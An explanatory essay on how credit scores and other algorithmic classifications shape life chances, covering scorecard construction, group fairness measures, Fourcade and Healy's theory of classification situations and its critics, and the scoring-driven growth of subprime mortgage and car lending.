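# Algorithmic classification and life chances: how scoring systems allocate credit, jobs and services

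## Scores, categories and life chances

Algorithmic classification is the use of statistical models to sort people into ranks or categories that affect what they can get. Lenders use them to decide who may borrow and at what rate. Employers use them to rank job applicants, landlords and insurers to screen customers, and public agencies to choose which jobseekers to help or which benefit claimants to investigate. The best-known example is the American credit score, which ranks people by their predicted chance of falling seriously behind on payments. The score is a number computed from a person's credit report, a record of their debts and payments. *Classification Situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) reports a claim by FICO, the company behind the most common version, that lenders use its scores in ninety percent of US lending decisions.

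The sociologists Fourcade and Healy argue that a person's place in a scoring system, which they call a classification situation, has become an independent cause of inequality. A sceptic would reply that scores mostly record existing inequalities that began in jobs, family wealth and discrimination. The scoring industry argues that scores reduce inequality because they replace prejudiced loan officers.

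### Life chances

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used the term "life chances" for a person's probability of obtaining goods, income, security and standing, given their position in markets. Breen (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Weberian Class Analysis*, shortens this to people's chances of gaining access to scarce and valued outcomes. Weber meant "chance" fairly literally. His *Social Stratification and Class Structure*, published in English in 1947, defines a person's class status as the "typical probability" of having certain goods, living conditions and satisfactions. People in the same class start with similar odds, though their outcomes may differ widely.

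In *Class, Status, Party*, Weber argued that life chances depend first on property. Someone who owns land or capital can wait for a good price, while someone with only labour to sell has to sell it to eat. Among people without property, life chances depend on the services they can offer.

Later sociologists used this idea to classify occupations. The most influential classification in the Weberian tradition, by the British sociologist John Goldthorpe, first separates owners from employees and then divides employees by their relationship with their employer. Breen explains that when work is hard to supervise or needs skills that are useful only in that firm, employers retain workers with pay scales, pensions and opportunities for promotion. When work is easy to check and the skills are common, they pay for the hours or the output. A person's job title can therefore tell us a good deal about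 their future. Goldthorpe and a co-author tested this against the risk of unemployment, the stability of earnings and how earnings change over a lifetime, and found support for it.

Weber also wrote that in the ancient city, the relation between creditor and debtor became a basis of class once a credit market existed. He thought the class struggle had since shifted to wages. Fourcade and Healy take up this remark, arguing that a theory that starts from occupations has trouble with inequalities that arise in credit, housing, health care or education. Whether scoring adds such an inequality depends on how scores affect the people they rank, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how scores are built.

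### How a score is made

A modeller builds a credit score from a set of old accounts whose outcomes the lender already knows. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure, in which the modeller marks each account as good or bad. Modellers typically mark an account bad if a payment is 90 days or more late, and may discard the account as indeterminate if the payment is 30 or 60 days late. By an old rule of thumb, a modeller needed at least 1,500 bad accounts. The big national scores are based on hundreds of thousands of accounts, or many millions.

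This sample is incomplete because a lender knows how its borrowers behaved, but not how the people it turned away would have behaved. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a US bank regulator's guide for examiners with text dating from 2007, describes the standard remedy. Modellers add some rejected applicants, normally about 750, and make assumptions about how they would have behaved, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much.

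Next the modeller looks for facts, recorded before the outcome, that separate the good accounts from the bad. Logistic regression, a statistical technique, gives each fact a weight so that together they best predict the logarithm of the odds of repayment. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen of the hundreds of candidate facts. The modeller then tests the model on accounts that were not used to fit it and rescales its output into points.

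An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a small lender fits a model to its old loans and ends up with this scorecard:

| Item on the credit report | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value, for everyone | 100 |
| No missed payment in the past two years | +40 |
| Card balances below half the limit | +20 |
| Oldest account more than five years old | +20 |

The lender has scaled the points so that at a score of 100, five people repay for each one who defaults, and every additional 20 points doubles those odds. The formula is score = 100 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 5). Ana has no missed payments, high card balances and an old account. She scores 160, which means odds of 40 to 1, or a default risk of about 2.4 percent. Ben missed a payment last year, has low balances and opened his first account recently. He scores 120, which means odds of 10 to 1, or a default risk of about 9 percent.

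To decide who gets a loan, the lender needs a cut-off, the score below which it does not lend. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, uses odds of 20 to 1 as an illustration. The invented lender might choose that figure if each repaid loan earns it $50 and each default costs it $1,000, because twenty repaid loans would then cover one default. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a score of 140, so Ana gets her loan and Ben does not. The lender could also accept Ben and charge him more, a practice known as risk-based pricing. At odds of 10 to 1, it breaks even if each repaid loan earns $100, provided the higher price does not itself make default more likely.

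The bank sets the cut-off as a business decision separate from the model. The FDIC notes that a bank can grow by lowering its cut-off and accepting more losses, so two banks with the same scorecard may treat Ben differently. It also warns that most scores only rank people. A bank has to work out for itself what default rate goes with a score of 140, and that rate shifts as the economy and the applicants change.

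### Three ways a score can be unequal

Average credit scores can differ between groups. The Federal Reserve Board matched 301,536 credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration and found lower average scores for Black and Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic White and Asian people, and for people under 30 than for older people. More recently, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census data for the whole population. By age 30, 73 percent of Black Americans had a delinquency of at least 90 days on their credit report, compared with 36 percent of White Americans. A gap in average scores may accurately reflect unequal circumstances, so it does not show that the score is wrong. It still affects life chances, because a lender that applies one cut-off to everybody will usually approve a smaller share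 of the lower-scoring group.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. If 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have the same score, but 20 of the first group default and 30 of the second, the score is miscalibrated. A lender that has only the score to use sees 50 defaults among 200 people and treats everyone as a 25 percent risk. It therefore charges members of group A too much for their group's risk and members of group B too little.

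Group B may well be poorer and have a lower average score, yet at any given score it gets better terms than its default rate would justify. The Federal Reserve Board found this pattern for Black borrowers, who fell seriously behind on payments more often than others with similar scores. Recent immigrants did better than their scores predicted, apparently because their short credit histories looked like those of young people. The Board had no data on wealth, employment or education, so it could not explain the differences.

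Chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more defaults between two groups of 100 people about one time in ten. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits often ignore this and report noise in small groups as bias.

Precision is a separate matter, and a score can be calibrated and still fail on it. Suppose, in another invented case, that groups C and D have 100 members each and that 20 in each will default. In group C the score splits people into 50 with a 4 percent default rate and 50 with a 36 percent rate. Everyone in group D gets the same score, which corresponds to 20 percent. Both groups have the same average risk, and the score is right about both. But a lender that accepts risks below 10 percent will approve half of group C and nobody in group D, although 80 people in D would have repaid. (A lender that accepted risks up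 to 25 percent would approve all of D and half of C, so it depends on the cut-off who loses from a vague score.)

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million Americans to measure how precisely credit scores predict default. For applicants the lender had rejected, they checked for later defaults on other debts, such as car loans. They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A widely used score performed 7 to 9 percent worse on this measure for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They attributed this mainly to the applicants' credit records, including thin files, which have too few accounts to support a precise prediction. Fitting a separate model for each group hardly helped. In their simulation of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would have cut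 the gap in approval rates by up to half.

Better modelling may help some groups of borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, built a machine-learning model that predicted default more accurately than a standard score for young, low-income and minority borrowers. However, accuracy can rise for a group without its gap to other groups closing.

### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

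The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to use race or sex in a scoring model, and the invented scorecard above complies. But suppose 73 percent of one group and 36 percent of another had missed a payment, as in the figures from Bakker and colleagues. The 40 points for a clean record would then put the groups' average scores about 15 points apart, even though the scorecard doesn't mention race.

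When a scoring system leaves out a trait such as gender or race, other inputs can stand in for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can do so in combination. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) tests for this by training a second model to guess the borrower's sex from the supposedly neutral fields and measuring how well it does. Deleting every input that correlates with race is hardly an option. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that income and debt correlate with race, and that lenders routinely use them because they predict repayment.

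*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper with ties to the lender Upstart, cites the Federal Reserve's stricter definition, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. The Federal Reserve Board tested for this by refitting its own model on people of a single race, among whom race cannot help the prediction. The scores hardly changed. The Board found that the length of a person's credit history was a partial proxy for age, but it found no substantial proxy for race. Racial proxies therefore did not explain the racial gap in average scores. The result covers items in credit records from 2003 and 2004, and it would be rash to extend it to browsing histories.

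Leaving race and sex out can even cause miscalibration. If only group membership explains why group A has 20 defaults and group B has 30, a model without it must give both groups the same risk estimate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that predictions from a model that included race and gender matched the actual default rates of all groups. Current law would not allow the lender to use that model. Not everyone would welcome the correction, which in the invented case would lower the estimated risk for group A to 20 percent and raise it for group B to 30 percent.

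### Compared with which alternative?

None of these measurements shows whether a score made inequality worse. Judging that requires a comparison with what would have happened without the score. The alternative might have been no market at all, a human judge, or an older and cruder score, and the same score can increase inequality compared with one of these and reduce it compared with another.

Cleo, a third applicant to the invented lender, once missed a payment but has low balances and an old account. She scores 140, just enough for a loan. According to the Federal Reserve Board, many loan officers put applicants through a series of hurdles. An officer who rejected anyone with a missed payment would have refused her. Compared with that officer's decision, the score narrows the gap between Cleo and Ana. If the lender would otherwise have lent to no one, the score opens a gap between Cleo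 and Ben, who still has no loan. An older scorecard that ignored account age would have given Cleo 120, so the newer one helps her but not people with short histories.

There is less good evidence on this than one might expect. Fishelson-Holstine, who was a vice-president of Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote that a lender moving from human judgement to scoring could cut losses by 20 to 30 percent at the same approval rate, or approve 20 to 30 percent more people at the same losses. That is a company's estimate of its own product, and it doesn't show who received the extra loans. The Federal Reserve Board concluded that credit had become easier to get over 25 years and that scoring had probably contributed. But the Board could find little direct evidence of scoring's effect because scoring had spread so long ago. In household surveys from 1983 to 2004, differences between groups in the use of credit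 mostly changed little or widened.

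## The theory of classification situations

Researchers who study inequality often share the sceptic's view that markets mostly pass on inequalities from elsewhere. In the 2013 article that set out their theory, Fourcade and Healy asked what would follow if companies' methods of recording and sorting customers also produced inequality.

### From class situation to classification situation

Fourcade and Healy start from Weber's definition of a class as a number of people who share "a specific causal component of their life chances". Weber called their shared position a class situation, which he said is "ultimately market situation", because it depends on what they can bring to a market and what they get for it. Fourcade and Healy apply this to the credit market as well as the labour market.

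They also think Weber overlooked how people can be assigned to positions in a market. In his account, people's property and skills decide how they fare. Weber knew how powerful files and official rules could be, but he did not connect this to markets, because in his day hardly anyone but states kept such records. Companies now keep them too. A lender can buy an applicant's score from another company, which treats its formula as a trade secret, and base its offer on that score. The resulting position is the applicant's classification situation. For credit, Fourcade and Healy define this as a market position that affects a person's life chances and brings a distinctive experience of debt.

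Ben, the applicant with 120 points on the invented scorecard, illustrates what the new term adds. If he had a twin with the same job, income and savings, who also missed a payment last year but whose creditor never reported it, the twin would score 160. The lender would accept the twin and refuse Ben, although they behaved the same way and a sociologist who goes by occupation would put them in the same class. The theory requires this difference in treatment to have lasting consequences, but it doesn't require the score to be wrong. If the twin's creditor had reported his missed payment too, the lender would have refused both brothers, and one could still ask whether the refusal harmed them further.

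Fourcade and Healy accept that score categories may overlap heavily with race and income. But they argue that companies produce the categories independently, from records of behaviour, and that the categories then have effects of their own.

They expect these effects to be strongest in countries like the United States, where many people borrow to pay for things that the state provides elsewhere. When they wrote, there were about 5.2 credit cards per adult in the United States, 1.4 in Britain and 0.17 in France. Many countries with larger welfare states had no private credit bureaus at all. If Ben lived in France, he might have no score, and a bad one would harm him less.

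### Sorting at the boundary and inside the market

Boundary classification decides who gets into a market. It can apply to whole groups, as when American banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race (a practice called redlining). It can also apply to individuals, as when a loan officer judges an applicant's manners or a computer compares their score with a cut-off. Within-market classification sorts people already in the market, giving them different prices, limits or treatment. Examples include interest rates that vary with a borrower's score and an airline's gold and silver tiers.

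Fourcade and Healy argue that scoring moved much of the sorting from the boundary to the inside. The invented lender can do the same. Suppose that a default still costs it $1,000, and that it stops charging everyone $50 and starts charging each borrower the price at which it breaks even:

| Applicant | Score | Odds of repayment | One price, cut-off at 140 | Break-even price for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
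| Ana | 160 | 40 to 1 | $50 | $25 |
| Cleo | 140 | 20 to 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Ben | 120 | 10 to 1 | no loan | $100 |

Ben now has a loan, so the market is more open. But the two original borrowers used to pay the same, and now the most expensive loan costs four times as much as the cheapest. Inequality fell if measured by access but rose if measured by price. Part of the new gap comes from Ana paying less, which hurts nobody. This kind of pricing can be called market-making classification when it turns people whom lenders could not price before into customers and a new market grows around them. Subprime mortgages are the best-known case.

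The figures in the 2013 article fit the pattern only loosely. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of American households with a bank account rose from 85 to 92 percent, and from 56 to 75 percent among the poorest fifth. The gap between the interest rates of high-score and low-score borrowers also widened greatly from the late 1980s. But a bank account is not a loan, as Fourcade and Healy point out, and from the mid-1980s the share of people who reported trouble getting ordinary credit grew in almost every group except the most privileged.

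Interest rate regulation changed too. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not enforce its cap on interest rates against a national bank based in another state. Banks moved to the states with the loosest caps, and other states weakened their own rules to compete. If a lender can't charge more than $60, it can't offer Ben a loan at a price of $100, however good its scorecard. Deregulation therefore caused some of the divergence in prices, but national trends cannot show how much.

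### Three experiences of credit, and the people without a score

People at the bottom of the scale can often borrow, but on terms that make it hard to get out of debt. Fourcade and Healy argue that many come to see these terms as normal. They cite 2010 focus groups in which the Center for Responsible Lending, an American consumer-protection group, talked to users of payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. Black participants were more likely to call the lenders useful and even fair, because it was "just so hard to get anything from the banks". White participants, who had often lost access to ordinary credit, talked of "loans from hell".

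Middle-class people borrow to get ahead, or at least to keep up, and Fourcade and Healy think scores matter most for them. Households in the second-richest fifth by income had debts of about 155 percent of their annual income in 2007, while the ratio for the poorest 40 percent was well below 100 percent. Middle-class borrowers also watch their scores. People with more income and education are more likely to check their score or obtain a credit report, and the likelihood tapers off only above $150,000 a year and among people with advanced degrees.

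Lenders compete for customers with excellent scores, who shop around, refinance when rates fall and use cheap credit to buy assets that may rise in value. These customers also gain most when the government tries to make borrowing easier. After the 2008 financial crisis the Federal Reserve pushed interest rates down, which one bond strategist called "monetary policy for rich people". According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fourcade and Healy cite, banks would lend only to people in the higher score brackets, such as those above 700.

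People who have no score, or one so low that it permanently keeps them out, rank below all of these. Fourcade and Healy call them the "Lumpenscoretariat", after Marx's Lumpenproletariat, the destitute people he placed beneath the working class. Most of them are poor. In a 2009 survey, 18 percent of people with incomes under $25,000 had obtained a credit report, compared with 56 percent of those above $75,000. Fourcade and Healy think that people whom banks ignore have little reason to check their credit reports, whereas economists tend to attribute such gaps to poor financial knowledge.

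Nearly all of this evidence groups people by income, education or race rather than by credit score. A sceptic could accept every figure and reply that rich and poor people have always had different experiences of debt. Testing whether the score itself matters would require comparing people with similar incomes but different scores.

The article ends with its boldest claim, that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations", meaning that scores may now help to determine who ends up in which class. This is partly because employers, insurers and landlords also consult credit records, so the same number affects a person in several markets. Expensive loans are also hard to repay, so people with bad scores tend to stay bad risks. Fourcade and Healy add that records of credit behaviour predict outcomes far better than education or race. This is the weakest part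 of the argument, since scores would also predict well if they merely recorded people's circumstances without shaping them.

### Data as a form of capital

Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, extended the theory from credit to digital records in general. They begin with what they call the data imperative, which leads organisations to collect as much data about people as they can, often before they know how they will use it. Organisations do this because professional advisers recommend it, other organisations do it and the technology allows it. A company that cannot use its data can probably find a data broker that has a use for it.

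People whose records look good then have an advantage, which Fourcade and Healy call "übercapital" or "eigencapital". They kept the second name, which comes from eigenvalues, quantities that statisticians calculate when reducing many measurements to a few. The idea adapts the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people can benefit from the right tastes or friends much as they benefit from money. Eigencapital comes from digital records instead, and it brings better prices, better service and the benefit of the doubt.

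One of their examples is an experiment by the sociologist Janet Vertesi, who tried to keep her pregnancy out of companies' databases. She paid in cash wherever possible and asked her friends not to mention the pregnancy on Facebook. When her husband tried to buy $500 worth of Amazon gift cards with cash, to pay for a stroller, the shop told him it had to report such transactions to the authorities. Hiding her data had exposed her middle-class household to the suspicion that people who rely on cash routinely face.

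Eigencapital measures how good a person's record looks, whereas a classification situation depends on how much a company can earn from that person. Companies may pay a lot for lists of people with gambling problems, for instance. A person with a terrible record may therefore receive many offers, most of them bad.

Fourcade and Healy also think that scoring changes how people judge inequality. One person may miss a payment through bad luck, while another avoids missing one because a parent paid the bill. On a credit report, both events look like choices. Everyone then seems to get what they deserve, which makes the outcome harder to challenge. They acknowledge that much of this is a forecast, describing eigencapital as existing "mainly in potentia" and the evidence so far as "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future".

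### How far does the theory reach?

In their 2024 book *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy apply the argument to society as a whole. They distinguish nominal classification, which sorts things by kind, from ordinal classification, which puts them in order. They argue that companies, governments and individuals increasingly use a score or ranking first when deciding who gets what.

Reviewers admired *The Ordinal Society* but doubted how widely its argument applies. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, asked why anyone would build a single ranking out of all of a person's data, when a credit-card company and a university want to know different things. Apart from China's social credit system, she saw little evidence of a move toward one. She also found the argument inconsistent. If the ordinal society is new, it ought to produce new inequalities, but much of the book is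 about how it reproduces or magnifies old ones.

Fourcade and Healy replied that they had never predicted a single score. A credit score is part of a person's eigencapital, they wrote, but it represents the whole about as poorly as a diploma represents someone's cultural capital. This answers the objection, but if eigencapital is a person's standing on whatever measures an institution cares about, it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it. The idea is easier to test when it concerns conversion, meaning whether a good record in one market benefits a person in another.

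In the same symposium, Krippner pointed out that car insurers still set prices largely by groups such as age, gender and marital status, although they have talked for years about devices that track each customer's driving. Pardo-Guerra wondered where the ordinal society exists at all. Smartphones are common in Mexico and Brazil, and credit scores matter there, but neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that Americans use to track their scores. Fourcade and Healy agreed that the differences between countries need study, though they thought insurers were catching up fast. The book's two main examples are the United States and China, and it would be unwise to generalise from them to other countries.

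### Why people with the same score rarely organise

People who share a score do not seem to form groups, even where scores matter a great deal. In *Comment and Reply* (2025), Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues debated why. The exchange started from a 2022 article by Krippner and Hirschman that compared credit scoring with traditional insurance pricing. A car insurer's price table has a cell for, say, unmarried women of 20 with driver training who drive for pleasure. Everyone in the cell pays the same rate, and they can easily recognise each other as the same sort of person. Krippner and Hirschman call this a class-based system. Credit scoring is attribute-based, meaning it gives each person points for separate attributes and adds them up.

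The invented scorecard shows why this might matter. Cleo reached 140 points with a missed payment, low balances and an old account. Dan, a new applicant, also scores 140, with no missed payments, high balances and a recent account. They get the same offer although they differ on every item in the scorecard, and they would find it hard to say what they have in common apart from the score.

Krippner and Hirschman support the argument by comparing two feminist campaigns in the United States. Feminists fought for years over the use of gender in insurance pricing, and the National Organization for Women sued car insurers in Pennsylvania. But the organization's campaign against sex discrimination in credit faded soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s. Congress had just banned such discrimination, so the campaign may have faded because it had won. Krippner and Hirschman reply that discrimination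 continued by other means. They may be right, but the law and scoring arrived at almost the same time, so comparing two industries can't do much to separate their effects.

In reply, Fourcade and Healy argued that classes and attributes are two views of the same data. They used a textbook table of car accidents that groups people by sex, location and seat-belt use. In the class view, each group has its own odds of injury. Among urban men without seat belts, 812 were injured and 10,381 were not, which gives odds of about 0.078. Among rural women without seat belts, the odds were 0.30. The attribute view starts from the urban men's 0.078 and multiplies it by about 2.2 for living in the country, 1.75 for being a woman and 0.44 for wearing a belt. A rural woman with a belt then comes out at 0.13, close to the 0.12 in the table. A credit scorecard does much the same with points. Fourcade and Healy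 think that whether people organise depends on whether a category already matters in law or social life. They also blame the volume of data about behaviour, which makes each outcome look like the individual's own doing.

Krippner and Hirschman accepted the mathematics but thought it missed the point. Insurers could have priced individual risk factors at the start of the twentieth century, but professional habits and regulation kept them pricing by group. They conceded that scoring makes collective action less likely, not impossible, and that "subprime borrower" is a category people might organise around. They also allowed that the class-based half of their contrast might apply only to insurance. The dispute matters more for whether anyone will push to change the scores than for life chances, because a bad position can harm people who never organise.

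### Is a score a classification, and is a score band a class?

Brubaker made a more basic objection, that scoring isn't classification, because a classification needs classes and a score only places people higher or lower on a scale. FICO divides its 300-to-850 scale into five bands, from "poor" to "exceptional", to help consumers understand their scores, but lenders set their own cut-offs. The mortgage company Fannie Mae alone has six minimum scores, from 620 to 720, for loans assessed manually. Which minimum applies depends on the type of loan and the borrower's debts. Brubaker calls the groups that such cut-offs create "nonce-classifications", good for a single use, unlike race or gender, which affect how people are treated almost everywhere and for life.

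He thinks scores can still do harm. Broad categories are imprecise, so good and bad risks get the same terms, which protects the bad risks. A finer measure removes that protection, and even a perfectly impartial score could tie people's rewards more closely to their differences.

Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Categories All the Way Down*, had already given part of an answer. Companies divide scores into categories, but they also build scores from categories, such as "late payment". Decisions by third parties can therefore change a person's score. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks reduced the limits on many credit cards, and scores fell among people whose behaviour had not changed. On the invented scorecard, suppose Ben owes $400 on a card with a $1,000 limit. If the bank cuts the limit to $700, his balance is no longer below half the limit, and his score drops from 120 to 100 even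 though he has done nothing. The 2008 cuts are good evidence that a score depends on more than a person's own behaviour, though they do not show that the lost points changed anyone's life.

Krippner and Hirschman took a middle position. They withdrew an earlier statement that scoring aims to give each person a unique score, since many people share the same score. If 200 million people have scores between 300 and 850, an average of more than 360,000 people share each score. They still thought that scoring could create classes such as "subprime borrower". In their view, these classes, unlike those in insurance, do not exist until someone sets a cutoff score.

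Whether the people in one score band are a class depends on how strictly one defines the word. By Weber's minimal definition they are, provided that the band is a shared cause of their life chances. That is most plausible where many lenders use the same cut-off. Fannie Mae's six minimum scores differ by kind of loan, but each one matters to every lender that wants to sell it that kind of loan. Where lenders' cut-offs differ, two people with scores of 650 may be in the same position at one bank and have little in common elsewhere.

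Most sociologists require more of a class, such as that it lasts and that its members share an identity. Goldthorpe's classes are useful because a person's type of job helps predict decades of earnings, whereas a score can change every month. Comparing score bands with occupations is reasonable if people stay in a low band for decades, but not if they usually leave within a year or two. People do say that they have "bad credit", but they are more likely to blame themselves than to look for allies. It seems that a score band can be a class situation in a particular market but is rarely a class in any stronger sense.

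### Four testable claims

Much of the theory is too general to test as it stands, but it contains four claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. The score has an effect of its own. If two people have the same circumstances and the same past behaviour, the one with the lower score should do worse. This is hard to observe, because scores usually change when behaviour or circumstances do. A good test needs something that changes the score and little else, such as a law that removes old debts from credit reports. If people's lives go on much as before, the sceptics are right that scores mainly record inequality.

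2. The effects spread to other markets. A low credit score should reduce a person's chances of getting a job or a flat, or raise the price of their insurance. It is not enough to show that employers read credit reports. The reports have to change whom they hire, and the rejected applicants must be unable to find something just as good elsewhere.

3. Disadvantage accumulates. A low score leads to expensive credit, which leads to missed payments and a lower score. Suppose that a shock costs someone 20 points, and that each lost point costs another half a point the following year. The losses of 20, 10, 5 and so on add up to 40 points, twice the original shock. If each lost point costs only another tenth of a point, the total is about 22 and the loop hardly matters. Finding that people with low scores keep them is not enough, because someone who stays poor may have a low score for years without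 any loop.

4. Access widens while terms diverge. Scoring should bring more people into a market and also increase the differences in what they pay. Both have to happen, and scoring has to be the reason, rather than looser interest caps or cheaper money. The claim fails if the newcomers get much the same terms as everyone else, or if lenders shut out as many people as before. It also matters who moved. Prices can diverge because people like Ben pay more than they used to, because people like Ana pay less, or because Ben previously could not borrow at any price.

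## How credit scores created new loan markets in the United States and Kenya

If scoring widens access to credit while making its terms more unequal, the effect should be easiest to see in markets that barely existed before lenders had scores. Subprime mortgages in the United States and phone loans in Kenya are two good examples to examine. Both involve market-making classification, because lenders found a way to price loans for people they used to refuse.

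### How a price replaces a refusal

Suppose a lender pays 5 percent a year for its funds and makes one-year loans. Borrowers who default pay no interest and return only 40 percent of the principal. If a borrower's chance of default is p and the interest rate is r, then for each dollar it lends, the lender can expect to get back

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p

The lender needs to get back $1.05 for each dollar it lends to cover the cost of its funds. If it charges everyone 10 percent interest, it breaks even on a borrower whose chance of default is about 7.1 percent and refuses anyone riskier. It would reject Ben, the applicant from the invented scorecard, because his default risk was about 9 percent.

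Under risk-based pricing, the lender sets a separate break-even rate for each borrower. Someone with a 2 percent chance of default pays about 6.3 percent interest, Ben pays about 11.5 percent, and someone with a 20 percent chance pays about 21.3 percent. The riskiest borrower now has a loan, but on $1,000 it costs $150 a year more than the safest borrower's.

Of 100 borrowers with a 20 percent chance of default, 80 will repay, and their interest covers the losses on the other 20. If lenders had charged everyone a single rate of 10 percent, none of those 80 would have received a loan. Whether the group is better off depends on where they would otherwise have found the money and on how defaulting affects the 20.

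The example depends on two assumptions that are often false: that the law allows a rate of 21.3 percent, and that the high rate does not itself make default more likely.

### From printed cards to a national score

The first commercial scorecards did little to open new markets. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how the operations researchers William Fair and Earl Isaac wrote to fifty large American lenders in the 1950s to offer a scoring system. One replied, and by 1958 their company, Fair, Isaac (now FICO), had installed its first scorecards at that lender. The scorecards were cardboard sheets printed with points, and they used only addition because the clerks had no calculators.

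Fair, Isaac's analysts built each scorecard from one lender's own files, so it was little help with people unlike that lender's existing customers.

The bureau score did not have this limitation, because it drew on records from many lenders. It also needed no details of income or occupation, so card companies could select people who had never applied and mail them an offer, as Kiviat describes in *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019). Between 1970 and 1998, the share of American households with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 to 68 percent. Kiviat thinks scoring mattered because it made screening fast and cheap, though interest rate deregulation also helped.

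Risk-based pricing spread in the late 1980s and 1990s, first in credit cards and car loans and then in mortgages. It changed which customers lenders wanted. A card company may earn almost nothing from a person who always pays on time and owes little. Kiviat quotes a credit-scoring textbook in which the ideal customer keeps a high balance and "misses the odd payment but does not default".

### How 660 came to define subprime

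Mortgages were a harder case because lenders often sell them, and the buyer needs to know how risky each loan is. The biggest buyers were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government had created to keep money available for home loans. They bundled many of the mortgages they bought into securities and sold those to investors. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, reports that before scoring, the two companies issued thick rulebooks for grading loans from A to D, and bought only the A loans.

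The grades were not comparable across lenders. Two analysts at the rating agency Standard & Poor's recalled that "one lender's 'A-' looked a lot like another lender's 'B'". Brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, could also edit the credit reports they submitted, so investors had little idea what a pool of B loans contained.

Freddie Mac wanted credit information that brokers couldn't change. In July 1995 it told lenders to use credit bureau scores and set a FICO score of 660 as the approximate threshold for a prime loan. Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold that October. According to people in the industry, it had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Freddie Mac's research had found that borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those with scores above 660.

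Freddie Mac meant a credit score of 660 as a soft minimum, and an otherwise strong application could make up for a lower score. It was still a screening rule, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept offering one rate to everyone who qualified for a given type of loan. But the scale also ranked people who scored below 660, and other companies used it to set loan prices for them. The subprime lender First Franklin had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it".

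Standard & Poor's helped make mortgages outside the prime market saleable. It used FICO scores in its system for rating pools of mortgages and tested other companies' lending software against those scores. In 1998, about 30 percent of mortgages outside the prime market had a credit score in their data file. By 2003 nearly all did, so investors could compare loans from unconnected lenders. In the first quarter of 2003, private companies issued $37 billion of securities based on subprime mortgages and $57 billion based on prime mortgages. Three years later, the quarterly figures were $114 billion for subprime and $67 billion for prime.

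Poon sums this up as a move from "control-by-screening" to "control-by-risk". Poon's account of how subprime lending became a large market is convincing, but it can't show how large the market would have been without FICO scores. Poon accepts that subprime finance could have developed using a mix of other measures, though loans would have been harder to sell on. House prices were also rising quickly, which made almost any mortgage look safe. When prices fell, the scores turned out to be poor predictors of which loans would fail.

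Poon notes that many people who took subprime loans qualified for prime ones, so the new market did not serve only people whom lenders had previously shut out. Some of these borrowers wanted the low initial payments, while others may have lived closer to a subprime lender. Subprime loans gave them a worse deal than prime loans would have.

### What scoring changed at one car lender

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Applicants had an average household income of about $28,000, and almost a third had no bank account. Until June 2001 the company didn't look at credit reports. Dealership staff asked about income and work, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began scoring applicants, and the paper compares 2000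 with the twelve months from July 2001.

The company raised the minimum down payment for the riskiest applicants to more than $1,000, and in some cases to $1,500. Almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car before scoring, and fewer than half as many did afterwards. These applicants had very little cash, and in related work on the same lender, two of the researchers and a co-author found that each extra $100 of required down payment cut the chance of a purchase by two to three percentage points. A $400 increase would therefore cut it by 8 to 12 points, which accounts for much of the fall.

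Low-risk applicants were about as likely to buy as before, but they took bigger loans and bought better cars. The average price of their cars rose by $1,125, while the average cost to the dealer rose by $431. The company lent these buyers more, which Einav and colleagues describe as more generous lending, but over half of the price increase was extra markup. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged around $9,000.

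The study covered one company and had no comparison group, and the economy weakened during the study. A recession might explain why fewer high-risk people bought cars, but it would hardly explain why low-risk people bought more expensive ones. The results also held when Einav and colleagues controlled for local unemployment and house prices. The risk groups are less certain, because the company had no scores for its applicants in 2000 and the researchers had to reconstruct the groups from income and debt.

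Scoring made this company's loan terms more unequal, as the theory predicts, but it reduced access to credit, which the theory expects to grow. Access fell because the company already lent to many people whom banks would refuse, and scores helped it identify which of them were losing it money. Some of the applicants whom scoring deterred may have been no worse off, because before scoring 70 percent of high-risk buyers defaulted and many of them lost the car.

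### Interest caps and payday loans

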